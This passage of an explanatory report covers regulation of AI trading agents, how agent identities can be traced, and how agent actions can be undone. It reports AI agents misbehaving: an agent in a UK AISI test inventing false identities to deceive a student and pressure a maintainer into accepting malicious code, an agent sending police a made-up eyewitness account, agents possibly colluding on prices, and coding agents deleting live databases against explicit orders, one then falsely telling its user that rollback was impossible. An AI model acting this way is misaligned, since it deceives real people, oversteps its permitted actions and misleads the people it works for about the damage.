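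The study used GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models. Newer ones could be better at coordinating or more reluctant to try. The study also didn't let new competitors enter the market, where in reality they might undercut overpriced sellers.

### What regulators and traders expect

Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her June 2026 speech that trading agents could respond to the same trigger in the same way and make a bad day in the markets worse. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. In September, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor,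 had since called for an AI kill switch.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has become more concerned about AI trading. In 2024 he argued that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch, and that "the buck stops with the manager" (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

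A market-wide kill switch for trading agents would be difficult to design. An exchange would need to know which orders come from agents, and an order from a retail investor's agent may look the same as one the investor typed himself. Stopping every agent would also remove some buyers. In Wang and Saxena's tests, for example, Gemini sometimes bought shares when the price was falling. Freezing only the agents that are selling might help more, but it would also prevent investors with good reasons to sell from doing so.

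Some evidence supports traders who think autonomous trading is still far off. Breeden, citing a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, says trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026 found that 80% of the firms that answered it in full used agents to support human decisions. 46% reported agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The categories overlap and cover all financial work, so the share of firms whose agents trade freely is probably below 2%.

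Retail investors may adopt trading agents before more cautious professionals do. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. Unlike a bank's trading desk, a retail investor may have no risk managers and little experience with automated systems. The Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited so far, but wants safeguards to grow with the agents' authority, which seems sensible. The Bank of England is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which puts AI portfolio managers in simulated markets to study how they behave together.

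American regulators are at an earlier stage. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and other derivatives, held a public forum on 28 October 2026 with one session on how its rules apply to agents. The agenda included no proposal for a new rule (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026). The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, asked who is accountable when software trades for a user, and gave the example of a refrigerator that earns a return on its owner's cryptocurrency (EconoTimes, *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents*, 2026). He promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*).

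US banking regulators have also left agents out of their main guidance on managing model risk. Ren and colleagues note that the April 2026 version excludes agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance therefore doesn't cover how a bank should test and monitor an agent, but the agent's trades are still subject to law, including existing duties on brokers such as Rule 15c3-5.

### What injured investors can recover

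The quickest remedy is for the exchange to cancel the trade. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $10 got it back, but one who had sold a $40 share for $20 did not, because that price was only 50% lower.

Exchanges set such thresholds because cancelling a trade also takes something from the other party, who may have acted in good faith and already resold the shares. After Knight's failure, exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the affected stocks. Knight bore the rest of its loss, and investors who had traded the other stocks at distorted prices had to accept those prices. Almost nobody in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash would qualify for cancellation under a 60% threshold, since the price fell by less than 10%. Current US thresholds are lower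 for an error in a single stock, but an exchange may still refuse to cancel trades that reflect real decisions to sell.

Regulators can also make a wrongdoer surrender its profits and compensate victims. In 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million for eight years of spoofing by its traders, including about $312 million in restitution to those who had lost money. That was possible because the bank was rich and investigators could identify the traders and the orders.

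Surrendered profits may cover very little of the damage. The man behind the Emulex hoax made about $240,000, while other investors lost about $110 million, so his gain would have repaid roughly 0.2% of their losses. A malfunction may produce no profit from which to compensate the people it harms, as with Knight's shareholders. A crash in which hundreds of agents sell at the same time produces none either.

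Investors who traded at manipulated prices can also sue for damages under US law, usually as a group, but they must prove the manipulation and show that it caused their loss. If an agent spoofed without being told to, they face the same difficulty as a prosecutor in proving intent. Victims of price-fixing can recover three times their losses under US competition law if they can prove an agreement. People who paid more because several firms' agents had learned, without communicating, not to compete would probably recover nothing.

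An investor whose own agent sold at the bottom may be in the weakest position to recover his loss. The agent had permission to trade, the exchange has no obvious error to correct, and a loss of $1,560 is too small to justify a lawsuit. He could argue that the broker or the agent's supplier should have installed an order freeze, and that argument will become stronger if such controls become standard. The Financial Policy Committee still considers liability and compensation for agents' transactions unsettled.

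## How an agent that hides who it is can be traced

Some people harmed by agents don't know whose agent they dealt with, or that they dealt with an agent at all, so they don't know whom to complain to. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that a Claude model under test had used false identities to deceive real people.

### The student and the fake engineer

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents attempting a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access, after AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. Between 25 and 28 July, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a program on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It invented several people and used them to press the program's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. In 10 of 122 runs with seven models, AISI found a total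 of 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had warned the maintainer about the code. Two accounts, one in the name of an engineer in Germany, insisted he was wrong. Demir told Reuters (2026) that he had begun to doubt himself and had thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me".

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI then notified GitHub and the GitHub users the agent had dealt with, and helped remove what the agent had left on the site. Those notified included Demir and the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). GitHub suspended the fake accounts. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and did not mention compensation in its account.

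*AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic stressed that the test took place under "deliberately permissive conditions". AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But the incident is good evidence of how little a deceived person can find out alone. Demir could see only account names, and these didn't identify a single agent, because some agents reused accounts that another had left behind. He learned the truth because the deployer was a government laboratory that monitored its own systems and chose to tell him, which a criminal would not have done.

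### Human, firm or authorised agent

An agent can pose as a human, as this one did and as Claude did when it sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account. A notice that the sender is an AI agent would correct the recipient's mistaken belief, even if it didn't name the agent's owner.

An agent can also pose as a particular person or firm. If a shop gets a message that appears to come from its bank, the shop needs proof that the bank sent it. A notice that an AI wrote the message is little help, because real banks use agents too.

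An agent may also be open about what it is and who runs it but claim authority it lacks. A purchasing agent might order furniture for a hotel that never hired it, so the seller needs proof of the hotel's permission.

Any of these lies works better when one operator tells it through many accounts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by using fake accounts to stream music he had generated with a computer.

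### How a verifiable identity works

Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that people must take responsibility for agents because people create them and set their tasks (Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*). Chan and colleagues describe technical systems that could make this possible. The central one, identity binding, confirms who a person or company is and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to the number plates and registries that connect cars to drivers.

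Suppose a hotel in York hires a company called Calder Sourcing, whose agent orders furniture. Calder first gives the agent an identifier, 7741. The identifier belongs to an instance, which is one running copy of an agent with its own user, tools and history. The model's name wouldn't be enough to identify the agent, since thousands of customers may use the same model for different jobs. If agent 7741 starts other agents to do part of the work, their identifiers can point back to it.

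Next, an issuer such as a bank checks that Calder, the company responsible for agent 7741, exists and gives it a signed digital certificate linking the agent to the company. The agent's software signs each message with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key in the certificate, but nobody can produce it without the secret key. Someone who copies only the number 7741 therefore can't pass for the agent.

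The hotel then signs a statement of delegated authority that allows agent 7741 to order furniture for the hotel, up to £10,000 an order, until 31 December. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) shows how to add such statements to OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people use one account to log in to many websites.

When a furniture maker in Norwich receives an order, its software verifies both signatures, checks the order against the limit and the end date, and looks up whether anyone has cancelled either document.

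Both companies log the message, the identifier, the time and the result of the check. Tang and Saadé also want logs to record how authority passed from one agent to another, because investigators may otherwise know what happened but not who permitted it (*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, 2026). Linking every mouse click to a company would be impractical, so Chan and colleagues ask whether linking groups of actions would be enough.

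The final element is revocation. The hotel can withdraw its permission, and the issuer can cancel the certificate if Calder turns out to be a fraud. The furniture maker must find out about either change before it accepts another order. It can check a list of cancelled documents, or the documents can expire unless someone renews them. With daily renewal, a withdrawn permission might keep working for up to 24 hours. Renewing every five minutes would cut that to five minutes, but 10,000 agents would then need 2.88 million renewals a day.

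The software around the model should attach the identity, because the model may not do so reliably. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. An instruction to give its true name could easily fail in the same way.

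### Tracing one false order

On 20 February the hotel ends Calder's contract and withdraws its permission. On 9 March, agent 7741 orders 40 chairs for the hotel at £150 each, a total of £6,000. The furniture maker's software verifies the signatures, but it last downloaded the list of cancelled permissions in January. The maker begins cutting wood and calls the hotel three days later to ask about the deposit.

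The hotel replies that it ordered nothing. The maker finds the message in its log, and the certificate names Calder as the company behind agent 7741. If the certificate had contained only a code, the maker would have had to ask the issuer for the name. The hotel then produces its dated withdrawal. Within an hour of the complaint, the maker knows which company deployed the agent and that its permission had ended. The agent placed the order because an employee forgot to remove the hotel from its list of clients, but only Calder's own log shows this, and the maker may need a court order to see it.

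English law gives the maker a good claim once it knows whom to sue. Anyone who claims to act for someone else implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. If they don't, they must pay for the resulting loss, even if they made an honest mistake. In Yonge v Toynbee (1910), solicitors kept acting for a client without knowing that he had become mentally incapable, which ended their authority. The court made them pay the other side's costs. Calder could reply that the maker should have checked the list. The maker might also argue that the hotel should pay, because the hotel's signed permission still looked valid. An identity scheme therefore needs a rule on when a cancellation takes effect.

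### Where the trail breaks

A signature proves that the sender had the key, but not that the sender was its rightful owner. If a thief copies Calder's key, messages the thief signs are traced to Calder, which must then show that it did not send them. The thief may be another agent, as OpenAI's July incident showed. A company can keep its key in a device that signs messages without revealing the key. It can also cancel a stolen key quickly, but only after someone notices the theft.

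When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no developer can see what it does, and nobody forces the user to attach an identity to it. The only log may be on the user's computer. Investigators might find an IP address, but Chan and colleagues point out that addresses change and that several people can share one.

If the agent runs on a rented server abroad, the hosting company may know who paid for it. Police usually have to ask the authorities in that country for the records, and a 2013 review for the White House found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. The host may have deleted its logs by then, or the customer may have given a false name. Police are unlikely to request the records at all for a small business that has lost £6,000.

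Tracing can also fail because the other party doesn't check for an identifier. Chan and colleagues note that websites will find it hard to demand identifiers from agents while also serving humans and older software, which don't have them. An agent without an identifier can pose as a human. As a partial solution, they propose a separate channel for agents. A shop could let identified agents search faster and place more orders than visitors to its ordinary pages, and could close the channel if a fault began to spread. This gives honest companies a reason to identify their agents, but a fraudster can still use the ordinary pages.

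Traceability is therefore much more useful against careless companies than against criminals. It would have solved the furniture maker's problem, but it would have done little for Demir unless GitHub had required everyone who comments on code to verify their identity.

### Schemes in use by 2026

No general system for identifying agents exists yet. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed identity standards among what was missing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. That February, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, limit their authority and record what they do, using existing standards such as OAuth where possible. The paper proposed a demonstration project but set no requirements for companies.

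The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on signatures for automated visitors to websites. Under its drafts, an operator publishes a public key, its software signs each request, and the website checks the signature. OpenAI introduced such signatures for its ChatGPT agent in 2025. They prove that a request came from OpenAI's service, but not which customer the agent was acting for or what that customer had authorised.

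Payment companies have done more to verify an agent's authority. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signatures to help shops tell approved shopping agents from other automated traffic. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a substitute card number that works only within limits the customer has agreed to. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the customer signs a "mandate" describing what the agent may buy, which the shop and the bank can check in a dispute. These schemes suit purchases, where a payment company can refuse a transaction that lacks the right credentials, but they don't cover an agent that only sends messages.

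There are few public figures on how many transactions use these schemes, and a company's list of partners is a poor substitute. The best measure of disclosure is still the index by Staufer and colleagues. Most agents in it didn't disclose by default that they were AI, but companies may disclose more now.

### Disclosure and impersonation law

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the provider doesn't have to reveal who is using the agent, so a company can comply fully and still leave a victim with nobody to contact. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could add an identifier to the notice telling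 people they are dealing with AI.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It bans using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It applies only if the bot's user intended to deceive, and a user who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law suits cases where a seller disguises a sales agent, but it is hard to apply when an agent starts posing as a human without instructions. It would not have covered the accounts that argued with Demir, because they were neither selling nor campaigning.

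The main US rule that applies to agents posing as a firm comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Since April 2024, the rule has prohibited anyone from falsely posing as a business or government body. The FTC can seek refunds for victims without proving that a company knew about the impersonation, which makes the rule more useful than California's against an agent that lied unprompted. To obtain penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation, the FTC must show that the company knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. The original rule does not cover impersonating private individuals, although the FTC proposed adding them in February 2024.

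### Must a shopping agent identify itself?

These laws mainly protect people who might be deceived. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are fighting over whether an agent must also identify itself to a website. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for a customer. Before Comet's release, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's agents were not welcome, and it sued in November 2025.

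In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), a US appeals court said the dispute centered on a missing user-agent string, a short piece of text that a browser sends to a website. With it, Amazon could have detected that an agent was active and blocked it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

On 4 August 2026, an appeals court cancelled a lower court's order that Perplexity keep its agent off Amazon's site. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so it had to show that Perplexity itself accessed Amazon's computers. The judges found that the customer accesses them, using the agent as a tool. The customer's browser contacts Amazon and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary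 shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

The ruling does not give agents a general right to conceal themselves. Judge Smith limited it to the meaning of "access" on the facts before the court and left open whether Perplexity could be liable under tort law. The judge also noted that Amazon can still set terms for its own users. Amazon could therefore ban customers from using undisclosed agents, though it would have to detect the agents to enforce the ban.

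On 10 September, the same court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity's servers contradict something Perplexity told the appeals court. Amazon has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

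Amazon doesn't need the string to trace an ordinary purchase, because the customer has logged in and paid. It would help if, for example, 500 customers complained about duplicate orders on the same day. Amazon could then see whether they had all used the same agent and, if so, pause that agent without closing anyone's account.

But a company that can recognise a rival's agent can also block it, and Amazon launched its own agents in 2025. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which Mozilla joined, argues that hacking law should not give companies a veto over how the public uses information on their websites, and that such a veto would harm competition. Amazon replied in court that Perplexity's agent created security risks and might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges found Amazon's evidence of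 harm weak.

Both sides have a point. A rule could accommodate them by requiring an agent to identify itself when it logs in or buys something, and by letting a dominant shop block an identified agent only for a reason such as fraud or a security flaw. Without that limit on blocking, honest agents would lose access and their makers would have good reason to disguise them.

### Privacy and the power to issue identities

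Identification also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. If someone's agent used the same identifier to contact a debt adviser, a trade union and a clinic, anyone who combined the three logs would learn a great deal about its owner. Attackers could also use a leaked log to find valuable targets and the services their agents visit.

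South Korea's experience shows that this danger is real. From 2007, the country required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two popular sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, after finding little evidence that it had reduced abusive posts. This is a strong argument against requiring everyone who comments on GitHub to verify their name, even though that would have made the AISI agent's deception harder. It is a weaker argument against identifying an agent that orders £6,000 of furniture, since a business that buys on credit normally has to give its name anyway.

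Tracing an agent does not require making its owner's name public. Chan and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an intermediary holds the owner's identity and reveals it only when necessary, much as an internet provider may identify a customer in a criminal investigation. Some certificates could confirm that a real person is responsible for the agent without identifying that person. An agent could also use a different identifier with each business to make it harder for them to combine their records.

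Checking whether an agent's certificate has been cancelled can undermine this protection. If a shop asks the issuer before every sale, the issuer learns where the agent shops. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues certificates to websites, stopped answering similar queries in 2025, mainly because they could reveal which sites people visited, and now publishes lists of cancelled certificates instead. A shop that downloads the whole list reveals nothing about any one customer, but it must update its copy often enough to catch recent cancellations, which the furniture maker failed to do.

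Issuers would also gain power over the businesses they certify. If most shops accepted certificates only from two payment networks, a company that lost its certificate could no longer use agents to buy supplies, even if no court had found any wrongdoing. The company should at least receive reasons and a quick appeal. More issuers would weaken each one's power, but they might compete by checking less. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites and often failed to make the checks it advertised. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews. An issuer of agent identities would have a stronger reason to check its customers if it had to compensate people who relied on a certificate it granted carelessly.

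## Which agent actions can be undone

How much a company can undo depends on what the agent did and on who has already acted on the result. The furniture maker in Norwich learned who had sent it the false order within an hour of complaining, but by then it had begun cutting the wood.

### Undo instead of approval

In 2024, a person usually checked what a language model proposed before any software carried it out. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the command that produces it. They proposed letting the agent act first, while giving the user an undo function and limiting the damage from actions that cannot be undone.

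GoEX is software that sits between a model and the services it uses. When the model acts through another company's service, GoEX looks for a matching reverse action in a table. If there isn't one, it prompts the model to write one and records whether it worked, so the same mistake should happen only once, though a single failure may still lose the data. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to the actions in it. They have to choose the reverse actions carefully. For example, "delete message" is not a safe reverse of "send message" if the delete command also takes the number of messages to remove.

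When no reverse action exists, GoEX limits which accounts the agent can access. The original version searched the user's request for service names, so a request to send a Slack message gave the agent access only to the Slack account. This test is crude, since "don't touch my bank account" also contains the word "bank".

Patil and colleagues described a design and didn't measure how often its reversals worked. Later studies have tested parts of the idea.

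### Four classes of action

| Class | Example | How to reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorable | An agent overwrites a file that has a saved copy | Put the copy back | Nothing, if nobody has used the wrong version |
| Compensable | An agent charges a customer twice | Refund the second charge | Fees, delay and annoyance |
| Cancellable for a time | An agent writes to a customer, and the mail system holds the message for an hour | Delete the message within the hour | Nothing, if someone notices in time |
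| Irreversible | An agent leaks data, installs malicious code on a stranger's computer or causes a death | No reversal is possible | The harm itself |

An action can move from one class to another as circumstances change. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or company the agent works for must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. In their tests, the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab containing an unsaved form. Chromium and Firefox recovered the text and Safari lost it, although the browsers' settings also differed.

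Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use, such as commands for editing files or sending payments. About 62% of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115 as irreversible. The researchers made these draft ratings with an AI system's help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to reverse. The figures also don't account for how often agents use each tool. Still, they suggest that a company can't assume most changes an agent makes will be easy to undo.

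Such ratings could let an agent take reversible actions freely and ask for approval only before the others. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to records of past tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and found that the rules wouldn't have reduced the number of requests. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rules would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule that asked before every change. Their rules did catch more attacks, pausing all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify, while the simpler rule paused 18. All 11 additional actions were caught because the rules treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

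### Saved states and rollback

To make a rollback possible, software saves a copy of the files or database, called a checkpoint, before the agent starts work. If someone later finds a mistake, an engineer chooses the latest checkpoint from before it, and the software replaces the damaged version with that copy. A company that saves a copy every hour can lose up to an hour of good work along with the mistake.

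Restoring a perfect copy can still destroy work other people have done since it was made. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a file, made a later edit to represent a colleague's work, and then restored the original file. The colleague's edit was lost in all eight tests. They had better results with a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's changes. It worked in all four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. Where both edits had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

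*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context, the text it is working from, back to an earlier point, but can reverse only some changes to the outside world. Restoring the context alone can be dangerous, because an agent returned to a point before it issued a refund has no record of the refund and may issue it again. Waghmare and Sufi describe ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects so that a restored agent doesn't repeat them.

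Keeping a record of the failed attempt can also help. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment together but preserves information from earlier attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback when its approach isn't working. It must give a reason, and it resumes from the earlier state with a note about what went wrong.

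Rollback can be very effective under ideal conditions. *Learning to Undo* (2025) tested it in two simulated environments with Q-learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Combining rollback with a way of estimating which actions were reversible cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by over 99% and raised total reward by 55–66%. The study found that rollback was the critical part. However, the agents were not language models, and a simulator can return to an earlier state far more completely than a company can after emailing its customers.

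### Transactions and sagas

A database transaction keeps an agent's changes provisional until the agent commits them, which avoids the need for a later repair. Until then, other users normally can't see the changes. When the agent commits, all the changes take effect together. If anything fails before that, the database discards them all. For example, an agent that moves £100 between two accounts in one transaction can't take the money from one without adding it to the other.

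GoEX can keep a database transaction open until the user has checked the result. This guarantees that the change can be undone, but other people may be unable to edit the same records until then. GoEX can also make the change at once and have the model write a command to reverse it. This keeps the database available, but the command may not work.

Rollback also stops working once a transaction commits. One database tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested committed every change before reporting back to the agent, so a later rollback command had no effect. The researchers could restore the old values only because they had saved them separately.

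Transactions work poorly for a job that takes days or involves several companies, because no database can keep all of them waiting. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a chain of smaller transactions that each take effect immediately and have a compensating action. Suppose an agent organises a school trip by reserving a museum visit, hiring a coach and charging the parents. If the charge fails, the software cancels the coach and then the museum visit, working in reverse because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

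A saga doesn't restore the original situation exactly. The coach company may keep a deposit, and another school may have wanted the museum slot in the meantime. A cancellation can also fail, so someone has to be responsible for completing it by hand.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that adapt these ideas to language-model agents. In SagaLLM, a model writes the compensating actions when it plans the work, and the system runs them in reverse order if a step fails. STRATUS keeps a list of its agents' actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a measure of the problem's severity indicates that it should.

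Both systems need a signal that something has gone wrong. All forty of the Leeds travel agent's purchases succeeded, so an ordinary saga would not have cancelled them. Automatic compensation therefore works much better when a step fails than when it succeeds but buys the wrong thing.

### Holding periods and trial runs

With a holding period, software queues an agent's action until a set release time, and a person can cancel it before then. Gmail's "undo send" works this way, delaying a message by up to 30 seconds. That is enough time to catch a wrong name but not to review 500 messages from an agent, so a company might hold those for an hour.

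Delaying an action can also delay the evidence that it was wrong. The Leeds company discovered its mistake because a customer read her confirmation, which she would not have received if the company had held the purchases. A holding period is useful only if someone sees a clear summary of what is waiting, such as "40 seats to Porto, 5 June".

Delaying an agent's actions can also cause problems. Fares can rise while a booking is held, and a customer locked out of her account can't wait an hour for a new password. It makes sense to hold bulk messages, large payments and deletions, and to send routine replies immediately.

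An isolated trial run lets a company see the result of an action before any real data changes. When GoEX uses a database reverse command written by the model, it first has the model create a small imitation of the database. It runs the action and the reverse command on the imitation in a sealed-off environment and checks whether the original contents return. The user sees the result before deciding whether to keep or undo the real change. This takes far fewer resources than copying the whole database, but the imitation may leave out an unusual record that would make the real reversal fail.

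Some services offer a "dry run", which predicts a command's effect without carrying it out. Patil and colleagues suggest that more services should offer dry runs for agents, so that users can preview and approve changes. Trials also have to be properly isolated, and Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were not properly isolated.

### One mistake and 500 emails

Suppose a swimming school in Bristol has to cancel one Tuesday class. A manager asks the school's agent to tell the 50 families in the class and refund each of them £20, but the agent selects all 500 families who swim on Tuesdays. At 10.00 it marks 500 lessons as cancelled in the customer database. At 10.02 it sends all 500 families a single email that shows everyone's email address. At 10.05 it requests £10,000 in refunds, £9,000 of it by mistake. At 10.45 a puzzled parent telephones the school.

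The school has a copy of the database from 9.59, but staff have taken 12 new bookings since then, and restoring the copy would delete them. An engineer uses the database's log to reverse only the 450 wrong cancellations. Two of the affected families have already moved their bookings to Thursday, so a member of staff has to ask them which day they want.

By 10.45 the payment company has paid 150 of the 450 mistaken refunds. The school cancels the other 300, which saves £6,000. It asks the 150 families to return the money, and 120 do, which recovers £2,400.

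The school sends a correction at 11.00. Some parents have already made other plans, and 20 children miss a lesson that was never cancelled.

| What the agent did | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Marked 450 lessons as cancelled by mistake | Reverse those entries | Two bookings to sort out by hand |
| Requested £9,000 in mistaken refunds | Cancel £6,000 and recover £2,400 | A loss of £600 |
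| Told 450 families something untrue | Send a correction | 20 missed lessons |
| Revealed 500 email addresses | None | Strangers still have the addresses |

A trial run would have shown the manager "500 lessons, 500 emails, £10,000" before anything happened. She expected 50 families and £1,000, so she would probably have noticed the error. The agent should also have changed the database first, requested the refunds next and sent the emails last, pausing for a check before each step that is harder to reverse.

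### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using an agent from the coding company Replit to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people who run software businesses. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had repeatedly told it not to change anything, including eleven times in capital letters.

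"I destroyed months of work in seconds," the agent wrote, according to Fortune (2025). It also incorrectly told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post on X that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that "the rollback did work". Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, which may just mean that he ran the rollback himself.

The Stack points out that Replit's published instructions already said that rollback covered database changes. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had no good basis for its answer about rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged that answer. After a deletion, a company should ask the hosting provider about recovery options instead of relying on the agent that caused the damage.

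Replit then began separating test databases from live ones and gave its agent access to the documentation. Customers can now return a live database to an earlier point in time, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. The Core plan keeps seven days of history, so a customer on that plan who notices a mistake after more than seven days can't restore the database to its state before the mistake.

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when it deleted the live systems of his online course platform, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The automatic backups were also deleted. Fortune (2026) traces the error to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that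 Amazon's cloud service, AWS, helped him restore the data in about 24 hours, after he upgraded to a support plan that adds 10% to his costs.

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single command to the hosting company Railway removed the database and its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the data, and PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Railway later restored the data and extended a policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

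All three owners got their data back, so a deletion can be easier to reverse than it first appears. But three cases that reached the news can't show how often recovery succeeds. Crane's post had attracted wide attention before Railway found a solution, and a less visible customer might have waited longer.

### Keeping backups out of an agent's reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. PocketOS's backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so the command that deleted the data would also have deleted any extra copies there. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* adds that Railway's system didn't prompt for confirmation, and that an access token with broad permissions let an error in a test environment reach live storage.

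Backups are safer in a separate account with a different password. The agent may be able to add a copy, but only a person using other credentials can remove one. Many storage services can also lock a copy for a fixed period, so that nobody can change or delete it until the period ends, not even an agent that has stolen an administrator's password.

Locked copies take up space. Keeping a full daily copy of a 100-gigabyte database for 30 days requires about 3 terabytes. Locked copies can also conflict with privacy, because when a customer asks a company to erase her data, the data may remain in those copies for another month.

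Backups kept for only 30 days don't protect against damage that goes unnoticed for longer. If an agent corrupts one customer record in 1,000 and the company finds out six weeks later, every backup from the past 30 days contains the errors. Keeping one backup from each month for longer would help, as would regularly comparing a sample of records with their earlier values. The company should also practise restoring a backup to learn how long a recovery would take.

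### When other organisations have already acted

A company can roll back its own agents' work, but if an agent has made a deal with another organisation or sent it data, the company can't undo that without the other organisation's help. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-boundary irreversibility".

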